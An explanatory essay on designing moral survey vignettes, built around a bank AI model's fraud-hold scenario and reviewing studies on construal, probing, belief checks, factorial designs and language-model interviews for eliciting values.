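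The third remedy, an *embedded natural experiment*, worked best. In this kind of story, chance decides the fact that the researcher wants to vary. For example, an army officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president dies and the army seizes power, and in the other the bullet hits the president's shoulder and democracy survives. A bullet's path has nothing to do with a country's religion or trade, so readers had little reason to picture different countries. Their beliefs about the country differed less between the two versions than with the other remedies, even about the alliances and trade that the second remedy had stated.

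An author could use the same technique to vary how long the bank's freeze lasts. In one version, the bank's fraud investigator reaches her desk on Friday evening and reviews the payment within an hour. In the other, she gets stuck in a lift and nobody reviews it until Monday. If the scenario gave only the length of the freeze, readers of the longer version might also imagine a worse bank.

Such stories have problems of their own. Another experiment tested whether subsidised childcare makes people more willing to accept a promotion, using a story in which a lottery decided who got a nursery place. Winners and losers still pictured somewhat different employers, possibly because winners assumed that there were many places and losers that there were few. Surviving an assassination attempt might also make a president more sympathetic. Dafoe and colleagues checked this with a reversed story, in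 which killing a dictator brings democracy, and people were again less willing to attack the democracy. However, both stories concern countries where a single assassination can change the system of government, and the results may not hold for more stable countries.

Versions of a scenario can also be information equivalent and still have high construal variance. If half the readers of each version pictured a European country and half a Middle Eastern one, the versions would be equivalent on average, but readers would still be judging two different cases. Dafoe and colleagues think it is generally impossible to stop people from filling in missing details in their own way. An embedded natural experiment can show how much one fact matters, but someone who wants Anna and Ben to judge the same freeze has to state the facts they would otherwise imagine differently.

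Readers' inferences are sometimes part of what a survey is meant to measure. In an earlier version of the paper, *Confounding in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2015) distinguish the effect of describing something in a certain way from the effect of the thing described. A bank that wants to know how the public would react to the headline "AI freezes pensioner's money" should let readers infer what they like, but it needs to keep those inferences out if it wants to know whether a customer's age should count.

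### Relevant detail and padding

*Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, by Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), tested how much choices about detail affect an experiment's results. The researchers repeated three political science experiments, each with more than 4,000 people, and varied the texts.

In one experiment, people supported a trade deal more when the United States would gain 1,000 jobs and the other country 10 than when the numbers were reversed. This difference shrank when the text included extra details that could bear on the judgement, which the researchers call "charged" context, but irrelevant "filler" did not change it significantly. In an experiment about whether to use nuclear weapons, a long text also weakened the effect of saying that they would work better than conventional ones, though added detail never reversed an effect.

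Readers of the longer texts were less likely to remember the fact the researchers varied, which is probably part of the explanation. But someone who knows five relevant facts should also give each one less weight than someone who knows only one. Brutger and colleagues recommend a short text to test whether a fact has any effect, and a fuller one to measure how much it matters beside other considerations. A bank writing a rule usually needs to know how much the fact matters.

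Other choices mattered less. Telling people explicitly that a scenario was hypothetical did not change the results. The results also did not depend on whether the country facing a nuclear attack was Syria, Bolivia, the invented "Malaguay" or unnamed. However, an endorsement from Donald Trump or Joe Biden influenced people more than one from an invented politician. Naming a famous chatbot in the bank vignette could have a similar effect, since many people already have opinions about it.

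### Asking test readers what they pictured

Authors can't predict every reading, so they often test their questions first. In a *cognitive interview*, a test respondent thinks aloud while answering a draft question, and the interviewer asks follow-up questions, or *probes*, about how they understood it. *Web probing*, which *Design of multiple open-ended probes in cognitive online pretests using web probing* describes as a later offshoot, puts the probes into an online questionnaire. This reaches many more people, but no interviewer is there to ask what they meant by an answer.

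The wording of a probe can produce the misreading that the interviewer is looking for. In *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) analysed 67 interviews about a health questionnaire. One question asked how important it was that people are judged by their own actions, not their relatives'. Interviewers then asked some respondents a yes-or-no question about a deliberately unlikely reading, whether they had thought mainly of judgements by strangers. They asked others an open question about whom they had pictured doing the judging.

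Across all the questions, people accepted the unlikely reading 45% of the time when the interviewer suggested it in a yes-or-no probe. With open probes, they mentioned it 23% of the time, usually alongside another reading. People without a bachelor's degree accepted the suggested reading 53% of the time, compared with 31% for those with one. A pollster who asks "Did you picture an elderly customer?" may therefore get a yes from many people who didn't, so it is safer to ask "Whom did you picture?"

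Web probes need similar care. Behr and Neuert (2023) give the example of a survey question about whether citizens should be able to engage in civil disobedience, followed by the probe "What does the term 'civil disobedience' mean to you?" They advise putting the probe on a separate screen so it doesn't interfere with the original answer. Behr and colleagues (2012) found that people gave more meaningful replies when the probe repeated the question and their answer, and that they were less likely to reply the more probes they were given. Closed probes, which offer ready-made answers, are quicker, but Neuert, Meitinger and Behr found in *Open-ended versus Closed Probes* that they bring out different themes and patterns of interpretation than open probes do.

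Probing can continue during the real survey. *Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing* traces the technique to Howard Schuman's 1966 proposal to ask a random subsample of respondents how they had understood a question. A pollster could do this with the bank vignette and publish the share who pictured a scam next to the share who approved.

### Checking belief as well as memory

Many surveys check only whether people remember what they read. A reader can recall that 60% of the bank's alarms are right and still think the bank made the number up.

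In *Information Exposure and Belief Manipulation in Survey Experiments*, Li and Gulotty distinguish receiving information from changing one's mind because of it. They reviewed 67 recent papers in leading political science journals and found only nine that checked whether participants had taken in the information under study. Reported pass rates on these checks ranged from 29% to 93%. They recommend also measuring the belief itself, if possible both before and after participants read the information.

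For the bank vignette, a memory check would be "According to the text, how many alarms out of 100 are right?" A belief check would be "How likely do you think it is that this customer was being tricked?" The answers to the second question can show how much the belief matters:

> effect of the belief = difference in approval between versions / difference in average belief between versions

Suppose one version of a scenario states a 60% chance of a scam and another states 90%, and approval is 12 percentage points higher in the second. If readers believed those figures, each extra 10 points of probability raised approval by 4 points. But if the belief check shows that readers' average estimates were 65% and 80%, only 15 points apart, then each extra 10 points of believed probability raised approval by 8 points.

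This calculation, a simple form of the *instrumental-variable* method that Li and Gulotty propose, keeps people in the sample even if they doubted the text. It works only if the stated figure affects approval only through the belief the researcher measured. If a figure of 60% also makes readers think the bank is incompetent, the calculation wrongly attributes any effect of that second belief to the measured one, which is again the problem of information equivalence.

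### Cases that really happened

Another way to make facts believable is to take them from history. Körner and Deutsch (2022) wrote 38 dilemmas based on real events for *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*. In one, the head of France's biomedicine agency in 2007 must decide whether test hospitals may adopt a new criterion for declaring death. The criterion would provide many more organs for transplant, but doctors could have revived a few of the patients who met it.

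A group of 545 Germans rated these historical dilemmas and some trolley-type ones on seven-point scales. They found the historical dilemmas more typical of real life (5.0 against 3.9), more plausible (4.2 against 3.5) and less absurd (3.2 against 4.7). The footbridge case scored only 2.6 for plausibility. The differences were smaller among 244 people recruited in the United States, with plausibility at 5.0 against 4.8, but they also found the historical dilemmas easier to take seriously.

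In both groups, people were more willing to endorse the proposed action in the dilemmas they found more plausible. This is a reason to compare only dilemmas that readers find about equally plausible. It doesn't show that plausibility changed anyone's verdict, because the dilemmas differed in many other ways.

A true story can also widen the range of ways people read a scenario. In the US sample, 49% said they knew the outcome of the real situation behind a dilemma about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those readers had facts and feelings that the text did not supply. Less famous cases avoid this, and a bank has plenty in its files. The facts of a closed case are plausible together because they occurred together, and the writer can look up a missing detail instead of inventing it. The writer would still have to avoid choosing the most memorable cases, which are probably the least typical.

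Körner and Deutsch chose events whose outcomes were nearly certain. They argue that when outcomes are uncertain, a reader can hope to save everyone and so avoid the moral conflict. A fraud alarm is uncertain by nature, so a scenario that removed the uncertainty would describe a different problem.

### Scenarios that readers classify alike

Researchers can also use scenarios that others have already tested. *Behavioral norms for condensed moral vignettes* (Knutson et al., 2010) offers short scenarios drawn from real life, with readers' ratings on several dimensions to help researchers choose among them.

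Another set, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, consists of one-sentence scenes in which somebody breaks a particular kind of moral rule, such as one against cheating or cruelty. About 30 people read each scene and chose the main reason the act was wrong, if they thought it was. The creators kept a scene only if at least 60% chose the intended reason and fewer than 20% chose any one of the others.

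This shows that most readers saw the same kind of wrong, but they may have pictured different people doing it. For instance, the set avoids mentioning social groups. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* reports a study that specified liberals or conservatives in some versions to test whether people's judgements depended on who was involved.

Selecting scenes in this way also removes the cases most useful to a value survey. Some readers will see the bank's freeze as protecting a customer and others as controlling one. Requiring agreement on the main moral issue might exclude the vignette, even though the survey is meant to measure this disagreement. It would be better to have readers classify the *facts*, such as how long the freeze lasts and who can end it, and to keep a version when nearly all readers agree on those.

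### The bank vignette in three steps

The original vignette had 27 words. The first step is to replace "suspects fraud" with stated probabilities:

> A customer tells a bank's AI assistant to transfer money to another account. The assistant's scam check raises an alarm. Of every 100 alarms like this, 60 involve a customer whom a criminal has tricked into paying, and 40 involve an ordinary payment. The assistant can't tell which this is.

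If Anna and Ben accept the figures, Anna can no longer treat the scam as certain, and Ben can no longer assume that the alarm is nearly always wrong. The text also rules out the possibility that a thief broke into the account and requested the transfer. Anna may still picture the retired man, since he could be one of the 60, and a vivid picture may influence her more than a number.

The second step is to state what the assistant can do and whether anyone can undo it:

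> The assistant can hold the payment for 24 hours, but it can't cancel the payment or use the money. The customer can't end the hold early, but decides afterwards whether to go ahead. Once money has left the bank, nobody can get it back. The law allows the bank to hold payments this way.

This rules out Anna's one-hour delay and Ben's wait until Monday. It also rules out the one-tap cancellation David imagined, so he and Carla, who both approved of the original, may now disagree. The length of the hold affects how useful the answers are. If the text promised a phone call within a minute, almost everybody might approve, and the answers would reveal little about how people weigh protection against freedom.

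The third step is to replace "Did it do the right thing?" with defined options:

> What should the bank have its assistant do after every alarm like this one?
>
> - Hold the payment for 24 hours.
> - Warn the customer that the payment may be a scam, and send it at once if they confirm.
> - Send it at once without a warning.
> - Let an employee decide within an hour whether to hold it for 24 hours.
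> - None of these.
> - I can't decide.

A "no" to the original question could have meant that the bank should have sent a warning, that it should have done nothing, or that software shouldn't make such decisions. The revised question has a separate answer for each of these. The words "after every alarm" rule out judging the assistant by how one transfer turned out. Each option describes what happens to the payment, because an option such as "treat the customer fairly" would be as open to interpretation as "equally" was in the dispute over the Moral Machine.

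The new version still leaves out the customer's age, the sum and the purpose of the payment. An author could use open probes to find out which of these gaps readers fill differently, and whether they believe the 60% figure.

### What added detail costs

The rewritten vignette has about 170 words, roughly six times as many as the original. Someone answering ten like it would read several pages, and the experiments by Brutger and colleagues suggest that many would forget the key figure. Difficult texts may also exclude weaker readers, so that the survey measures only the values of good readers. Li and Gulotty cite US government data indicating that 54% of Americans aged 16 to 74 lack proficiency in literacy.

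Each added fact also narrows the range of real cases to which the answers apply. Suppose an author adds six independent facts, each true of half the bank's alarms. Only one alarm in 64 would fit all six. If 80% of respondents approve of a hold in that case, the bank has learned little about the other 63.

A short text isn't necessarily more general, though. Participants in the nuclear bomb study found even the shortest version much more typical of the Middle East and North Africa than of Western Europe. The text left the location open, but readers narrowed it down themselves. A detailed text at least makes clear which cases people judged.

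Readers can also draw new inferences from new details. A reader who learns that 40 alarms in 100 are false may conclude that the bank buys cheap software, and one who learns that the hold is legal may suspect that somebody has complained about it. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a detail can even strengthen an existing inference. If their scenario had specified a country in the Middle East, where few democracies have a Muslim majority, readers would have inferred more about the country's religion from the word "democracy". Adding many details eventually produces combinations that readers won't find believable, such as a Western European democracy that tries criminals under Sharia law.

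Discarding people who misremember or reject the stated facts can bias the results, as in the studies that excluded people who denied that a drone could be a moral agent. Suppose half the respondents trust banks, and 80% of them approve of the hold, compared with 40% of those who don't. Suppose also that the stated probability of a scam makes no difference, so approval is 60% whether that probability is 60% or 95%. Everyone believes the lower figure, but half of those who don't trust banks reject the higher one. If the researcher drops them, approval in the 95% group rises to 67%, and the higher figure seems to have increased approval when the only change is that some sceptics were excluded. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the results for everyone assigned to each version, along with how many people failed each check.

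### Varying the facts instead of fixing them

An author who can't decide which facts to state can state different ones to different people, as in a factorial survey. One respondent reads that 30 alarms in 100 are right and another that 90 are. One reads that the hold lasts an hour and another that it lasts 72. The result is a set of approval rates that depend on the facts, instead of a single figure for "the freeze". With invented numbers, it might look like this:

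| Alarms that are right | Approve of a one-hour hold | Approve of a 72-hour hold |
|---|---|---|
| 30 in 100 | 55% | 20% |
| 90 in 100 | 90% | 70% |

A bank could use this table to write a rule that allows short holds after any alarm and long holds only after the most reliable alarms. A majority would support the rule in every cell.

Averaging the table would throw that information away and could mislead. The four rates average 59%, which looks like majority support. But suppose that 70% of the bank's actual holds are long ones after unreliable alarms, and that each of the other combinations accounts for 10%. Weighted by how often each situation occurs, approval is only 35.5%:

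> 0.7 × 20 + 0.1 × 55 + 0.1 × 90 + 0.1 × 70 = 35.5

The survey would have found majority support for a practice that most respondents reject in its usual form. A bank can use its own records to correct this, but a developer writing rules for a chatbot may not know how often each situation arises.

Randomly varying the stated facts doesn't stop readers from inferring others either. Dafoe and colleagues randomly varied alliances, trade and military strength, and readers still drew conclusions about region and religion from the word "democracy". Each additional fact also multiplies the number of versions. Five facts with three values each make 243 versions, so a survey of 1,000 people who read one version each would have about four answers per version. Researchers can still estimate the average effect of each fact, but they will struggle to detect effects that depend on a combination of facts,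 such as a long hold being acceptable only after a reliable alarm.

If each person judges several versions, the researcher can begin to see who would approve of a hold at 30%, who needs 90% and who would never approve. These differences reflect people's values more closely than differences in their answers to a single vignette. However, people who see the same story six times with a different percentage will notice the percentage, and may give it more weight than they would in a single case.

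## Letting respondents ask questions or state conditions

A factorial survey can show how much a fact matters only if its author thought to vary it. For example, an author who has never waited all weekend for a bank to answer the phone might not vary the day of the week. Respondents can bring in such facts themselves if a survey lets them attach conditions to their answers, ask for missing details or write the scenario.

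### From a condition to a rule

Suppose Ben can write a sentence about the bank's freeze instead of ticking "no". He writes, "Freeze the payment if fraud is likely and the bank can't reach the customer." These two conditions can combine in four ways, and Ben's sentence covers them all. The bank should freeze the payment if both conditions hold and send it in the other three cases.

A plain yes or no gives the bank much less information than Ben's sentence, which identifies a single complete rule. A complete rule assigns "freeze" or "send" to each of the four cases, so there are 16 possible rules (2⁴). Someone who answers yes would freeze the payment in the case they pictured, but the bank doesn't know which case that was, so the answer excludes only the rule that never freezes anything and leaves the other 15.

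The bank can also combine conditional answers. Suppose 40 of 100 respondents agree with Ben, 35 would freeze the payment whenever fraud is likely, and 25 would never freeze it.

| Fraud | Customer | Respondents who would freeze the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Out of reach | 75 |
| Likely | Within reach | 35 |
| Unlikely | Out of reach | 0 |
| Unlikely | Within reach | 0 |

A majority supports a freeze only in the first case, which is the same rule as Ben's. If the bank had given these people the original vignette, it could have counted anywhere from 0 to 75 yeses, depending on what they pictured.

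A conditional answer can still be ambiguous. By "likely", Ben may mean 90 alarms in 100 and someone else 60, and "can't reach" could mean one unanswered call or an hour of trying. People may also state a rule they don't follow. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) asked people which email addresses software should accept. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Researchers who ask for conditions should therefore ask for numbers where they can, and test the resulting rule on a few cases.

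Software can do some of this work. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a language model questions a user about household tasks until it judges that it has enough information, then writes rules for choosing between possible actions. Protecting bank customers also involves turning answers into rules, although it is harder to specify than tidying a kitchen.

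### Asking about the fact that matters most

Few people will list all their conditions without help, so it is useful to know which facts to ask about. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) trains a system to find them. The system works with Delphi, an AI model that judges a short description of an action as good, OK or bad. If the action is offering someone a cup of coffee, "Who did you offer it to?" is a more useful question than "When did you offer it?" The recipient could be a colleague or a toddler, whereas few answers about the time would change the verdict.

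During training, the system writes a question and a second model invents two answers, one that supports the usual verdict and one that weakens it. Delphi judges the action again with each answer added. The further apart its two judgements are, the larger the system's reward:

> reward = H(average of the two judgements) − average of H(each judgement)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and each judgement is a set of probabilities for the possible verdicts. With logarithms to base 2, the reward runs from 0 to 1. Suppose there are only two verdicts, and Delphi gives the bank's freeze a 90% chance of being acceptable if a scammer is on the phone and a 10% chance if the customer is paying a deposit. A question that distinguishes these two cases gets a reward of 0.53. If the chances were 60% and 70% instead, the reward would be 0.01.

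Pyatkin and colleagues tested the system's questions by having people judge a situation and then try to think of one answer that would support their judgment and one that would reverse it. People could think of both for 44% of the system's questions and 37% of questions that simply asked why. A survey author without such a system would therefore lose fairly little by asking "why?"

The training data also show how much people differ in what they want to know. For each of 6,425 situations, five people each wrote a question, and any two wrote exactly the same question in only 10% of the situations. When the situation was "tipping people decently", one asked whether the service was good and another whether the person could afford to tip. Counting only exact matches exaggerates the variety, since three of the five questions about tipping were about the service.

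Pyatkin and colleagues designed the system for someone who knows the facts. In a survey about an invented bank customer, the respondent doesn't know them either, so the survey could instead ask, "What would you want to know before deciding, and how would it change your answer?" This avoids suggesting a particular fact. Conrad, Davis and colleagues found that people often accept an interpretation that an interviewer suggests. Pyatkin and colleagues had the same concern and told their question writers to avoid yes-or-no questions where possible.

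Later work relies less on Delphi's verdicts, which are sometimes unreliable. The system in *Morality is Contextual* groups scenarios that drew a similar spread of human ratings, and learns from them which circumstances change people's judgement of an action. It scored about 60% for agreement with the majority's judgements, roughly double the score of a language model asked directly. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, gives credit for avoiding unwarranted assumptions, such as those about people's motives, and allows answers whose conclusions depend on facts not given. Both projects concern how models reason, and neither tests whether letting respondents ask questions improves a survey.

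### Interviews by language models

A language model can also ask a series of questions, each depending on the previous answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes and then predict their answers to new questions. The study had 388 participants and covered three topics, including when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. One participant drew a distinction that a single verdict on stealing bread would have hidden. They approved of stealing to feed a starving child, but not of stealing from a closed shop when you could afford to pay, because that would damage the shop.

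The interviews improved GPT-4's predictions about bread compared with having no information about the person, but not significantly more than a paragraph participants wrote about their own views did. With only 20 to 30 people per method for each topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less so.

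Researchers have since tried to improve how models choose questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that learns to ask broad questions before detailed ones. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari (2026) combined a language model with a statistical method for choosing the next question, but tested it only on simulated investors.

Asking people more questions doesn't necessarily help predict how they'll respond to a dilemma. For *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), 46 adults spent about an hour answering a language model's questions about themselves and then responded to 25 short moral dilemmas. Another model predicted their responses correctly 40.0% of the time with the interview transcripts and 39.2% of the time with no information about the person. Guessing the most common response was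 right 40.7% of the time. Among the 26 people who answered both tailored and fixed follow-up questions, predictions were no more accurate with the tailored questions than with the four fixed ones.

An AI system checked the wrong predictions and found that in 85% of them, nothing in the transcript favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. People had talked about their fears, values and relationships, but this rarely settled what they would do in a specific dilemma. Interviewing someone about their general values is therefore a poor substitute for asking them about the case itself.

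The scores may also be low because the 25 dilemmas were brief hypotheticals. Some responses probably depended on what the participant happened to picture, and even a perfect interview about values couldn't have predicted those. Other studies use similar tests. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) drew moral profiles from role-playing games and checked them against ten yes-or-no vignettes, including one about whether to scan a QR code for a discount at a café.

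Asking about reasons for specific choices has worked better. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had 450 people choose between two actions in 20 everyday dilemmas. After each choice, the software showed some participants three guesses about what they cared about, such as privacy or tradition. When participants could keep or delete each guess, the software predicted their other choices 4.5 percentage points more accurately than it did from their choices alone. When they could adjust each guess on a five-point scale, the gain was 2.3 points. The corrections helped most when the software had only a few choices to work from. But all the guesses came from a list of ten themes, so participants could not say what they had assumed about a dilemma, such as that the customer was elderly.

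In a parallel study of film preferences, keeping or deleting the guesses did not improve the predictions, but participants still preferred the summaries of their taste that used their corrections. People can evidently endorse a description of what they want even when it predicts their choices no better than the alternative.

An interview may reveal more about what people have in mind than about how they will choose. A larger study from June 2026, also called *AI Conversational Interviewing*, combined a chatbot interview about migration with a standard survey of the same 571 people in Germany. Supporters of two parties, the SPD and the FDP, had fairly similar average views on restricting immigration, but social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters talked about and 9% of what FDP supporters talked about.

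### Moral graph elicitation

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) presents a more elaborate procedure, *moral graph elicitation*. Participants say what an AI should pay attention to in a situation, then judge which of those considerations are wiser.

Each participant chooses a request that someone might make to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. An interviewer chatbot running on GPT-4 then asks the participant what the reply to the request should take into account. If the participant answers with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the interviewer asks what good thing the rule protects, when the participant has acted on it, or what someone they admire would pay attention to.

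The interviewer then writes a *values card*, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to look for. One card might be about helping the girl make her own choice, and another about finding people in her life with more experience. The participant edits the card until it seems right, and software merges cards that express the same value. A language model also labels the request's moral contexts, such as "When advising someone in distress".

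Next, GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another in a given context. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. "Wiser" means that the new value clarifies what really mattered about the old one, or balances it with other concerns. If most participants agree, the graph gains a link from the old value to the new one. PageRank, an algorithm originally used to rank web pages, then ranks the values. A value gains more from a link if the value it improves on ranks highly.

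For the bank's freeze, Anna's card might be about looking for signs that somebody is pressuring the customer, and Ben's about looking for deadlines that the customer would miss. The graph could mark Anna's value as wiser when a payment resembles a known scam and Ben's as wiser when a delay would be costly. Participants would still have to decide which value is wiser when both are true.

The trial involved 500 people, chosen to represent the US population by age, sex and politics, and produced 85 values and 100 links. The median participant took 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89% thought their value's position in the graph was fair. "Informed Autonomy", the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion, rose to the top as more people's judgements entered the graph, but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

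Klingefjord and colleagues argue that the procedure avoids most conflicts between values. Some conflicts disappear when people replace slogans with what they actually care about, and others disappear because each value suits a different context. Participants can often settle a remaining conflict by agreeing on a value that balances the two. In the roughly 4% of cases where they couldn't, the graph provides no recommendation.

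The argument about contexts fits Anna and Ben well, but the trial gives it limited support. A label such as "When advising someone in distress" doesn't show what participants pictured. One may have imagined a girl of 14 whose parents don't know, and another a student of 19. In a separate check, participants selected the values they thought wise for their chosen request. They selected 38.2% of the values that came from that request and 38.3% of those that came from the other two. The researchers take this as a sign that the values apply widely, but it could also mean that the values weren't closely tied to their contexts. However, the software had picked values related to each participant's own, which would have made the two groups more alike.

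Another weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of value look like a gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may be a response to good storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by showing some participants the same change in reverse. The high approval of the graph doesn't rule this out, since Wojtowicz and colleagues' participants also endorsed summaries that predicted their choices no better.

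*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) has since made the method part of a broader proposal for aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value, and cites the 2024 work as a demonstration. *AI and My Values* (2026) tests people's reactions to a simpler way of getting values from conversation. A language model inferred participants' values from their casual chats with a chatbot, and interviewers then asked them what it had got right and what it had missed.

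### Scenarios that respondents write

Respondents can also write the whole scenario, which shows many of the facts they have in mind. In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) asked 106 people in the United States to write a short story about how personal chatbots might affect individuals or society. Each story needed a time and place, characters with goals, and events that led to some effect. After writing at least 1,000 characters of text, participants explained why the effect mattered to them and how it related to their values.

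This helps researchers discover concerns they would not have thought of, but it is a poor way to measure how many people hold them, since someone who writes about privacy may care just as much about fraud. Kieslich and colleagues also asked for creative stories and paid a bonus for the best tenth, which may have encouraged unusual plots. Everyone judged a different story, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would agree about the same one.

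*I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) combined scenarios from researchers with details from participants. Young adults saw four scenarios about using chatbots to cope with emotions and picked the two closest to their own experience. They designed a chatbot for each by arranging cards, and explained what would make them more or less comfortable with its involvement. A survey about the bank could similarly ask respondents to finish the vignette in two ways, one that makes the freeze right and one that makes it wrong. The differences between the two endings would show which facts their verdict depends on.

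### Comparisons with simpler methods

The main studies compared their designs with very different alternatives.

| Design | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|
| Correcting a model's guesses (Wojtowicz and colleagues) | The same people's choices without the corrections |
| Five-minute interview about bread (Li and colleagues) | A paragraph written by the participant |
| One-hour interview (Su and colleagues) | No information about the person, and the most common answer |
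| Clarifying questions (Pyatkin and colleagues) | Questions from simpler systems |
| Moral graph (Klingefjord and colleagues) | A process in which people vote on short statements |
| Respondents' own stories (Kieslich and colleagues) | No other method |

Only Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their design against plain answers to the same short dilemmas, and they measured prediction, not what people had pictured. Moral graph elicitation got better ratings than voting on statements for trust and for expressing what participants cared about, but that comparison didn't include a plain vignette. Researchers have shown that moral graphs, clarifying questions and respondent-written stories are feasible, but not that any of them reveals people's values better than a vignette does.

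A direct test would randomly assign people to a plain vignette, a vignette that asks for conditions, or an interview. Everyone would then judge the same detailed cases, perhaps from a bank's files, and researchers would see which method's answers best predicted those judgements.

### Influence, comparability and time

An interviewer that helps people think of missing facts can also push them towards an answer. For example, asking "What if he's about to lose his life savings?" favours the freeze. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that a chatbot's moral advice influenced people even without an argument. Li and colleagues saw no sign that their interviews had changed people's views, but they compared small groups, and their interviewer was not supposed to give advice.

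The language model also has to interpret what people say. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models on everyday disputes. In 37.9% of the disputes, verdicts stayed the same after small changes of wording but flipped when the conflict was told from a different point of view. A model with this weakness might summarise Ben's answer differently if he wrote as the customer instead of the bank. When the predicting model in Su and colleagues' study misread evidence in the transcript, it tended to assume that people would follow rules and keep the peace, although they had been pragmatic. Respondents should therefore be able to read and correct whatever a model records as their view.

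Answers are harder to compare if people receive different facts. If Ben asks whether the bank is open at weekends and Anna doesn't, they judge different freezes. In conversational interviewing, interviewers at least base every explanation on the same official definition. A vignette's author could similarly write all the answers in advance and give the same answer to everyone who asks a given question. The survey could record each person's first verdict and questions, then show everyone the full list of facts and ask for a second verdict. The second verdicts would be comparable, and the questions would show what people had found missing.

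In 250 hours of respondents' time, researchers can conduct 1,000 interviews of 15 minutes each or collect 15,000 answers to a one-minute vignette. Longer sessions may also tire respondents or lead them to drop out. In the German migration study, 1,039 people were assigned to an interview, but only 571 remained in the analysis. About a quarter were lost because the software couldn't match their interview to their survey, and others didn't finish, especially if they had to speak instead of type. In typed interviews, answers became shorter after about the tenth exchange. In early tests, a newer model asked too many follow-up questions, so the researchers kept the older one.

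A bank or an AI developer could limit the cost by first interviewing a small, varied group and listing the conditions they mention. It could then state those conditions as facts in different versions of a vignette for a much larger sample. For example, if Ben mentioned the weekend in his interview, one version could say that the freeze lasts until Monday, and thousands of people who had never thought of the weekend could judge that case.
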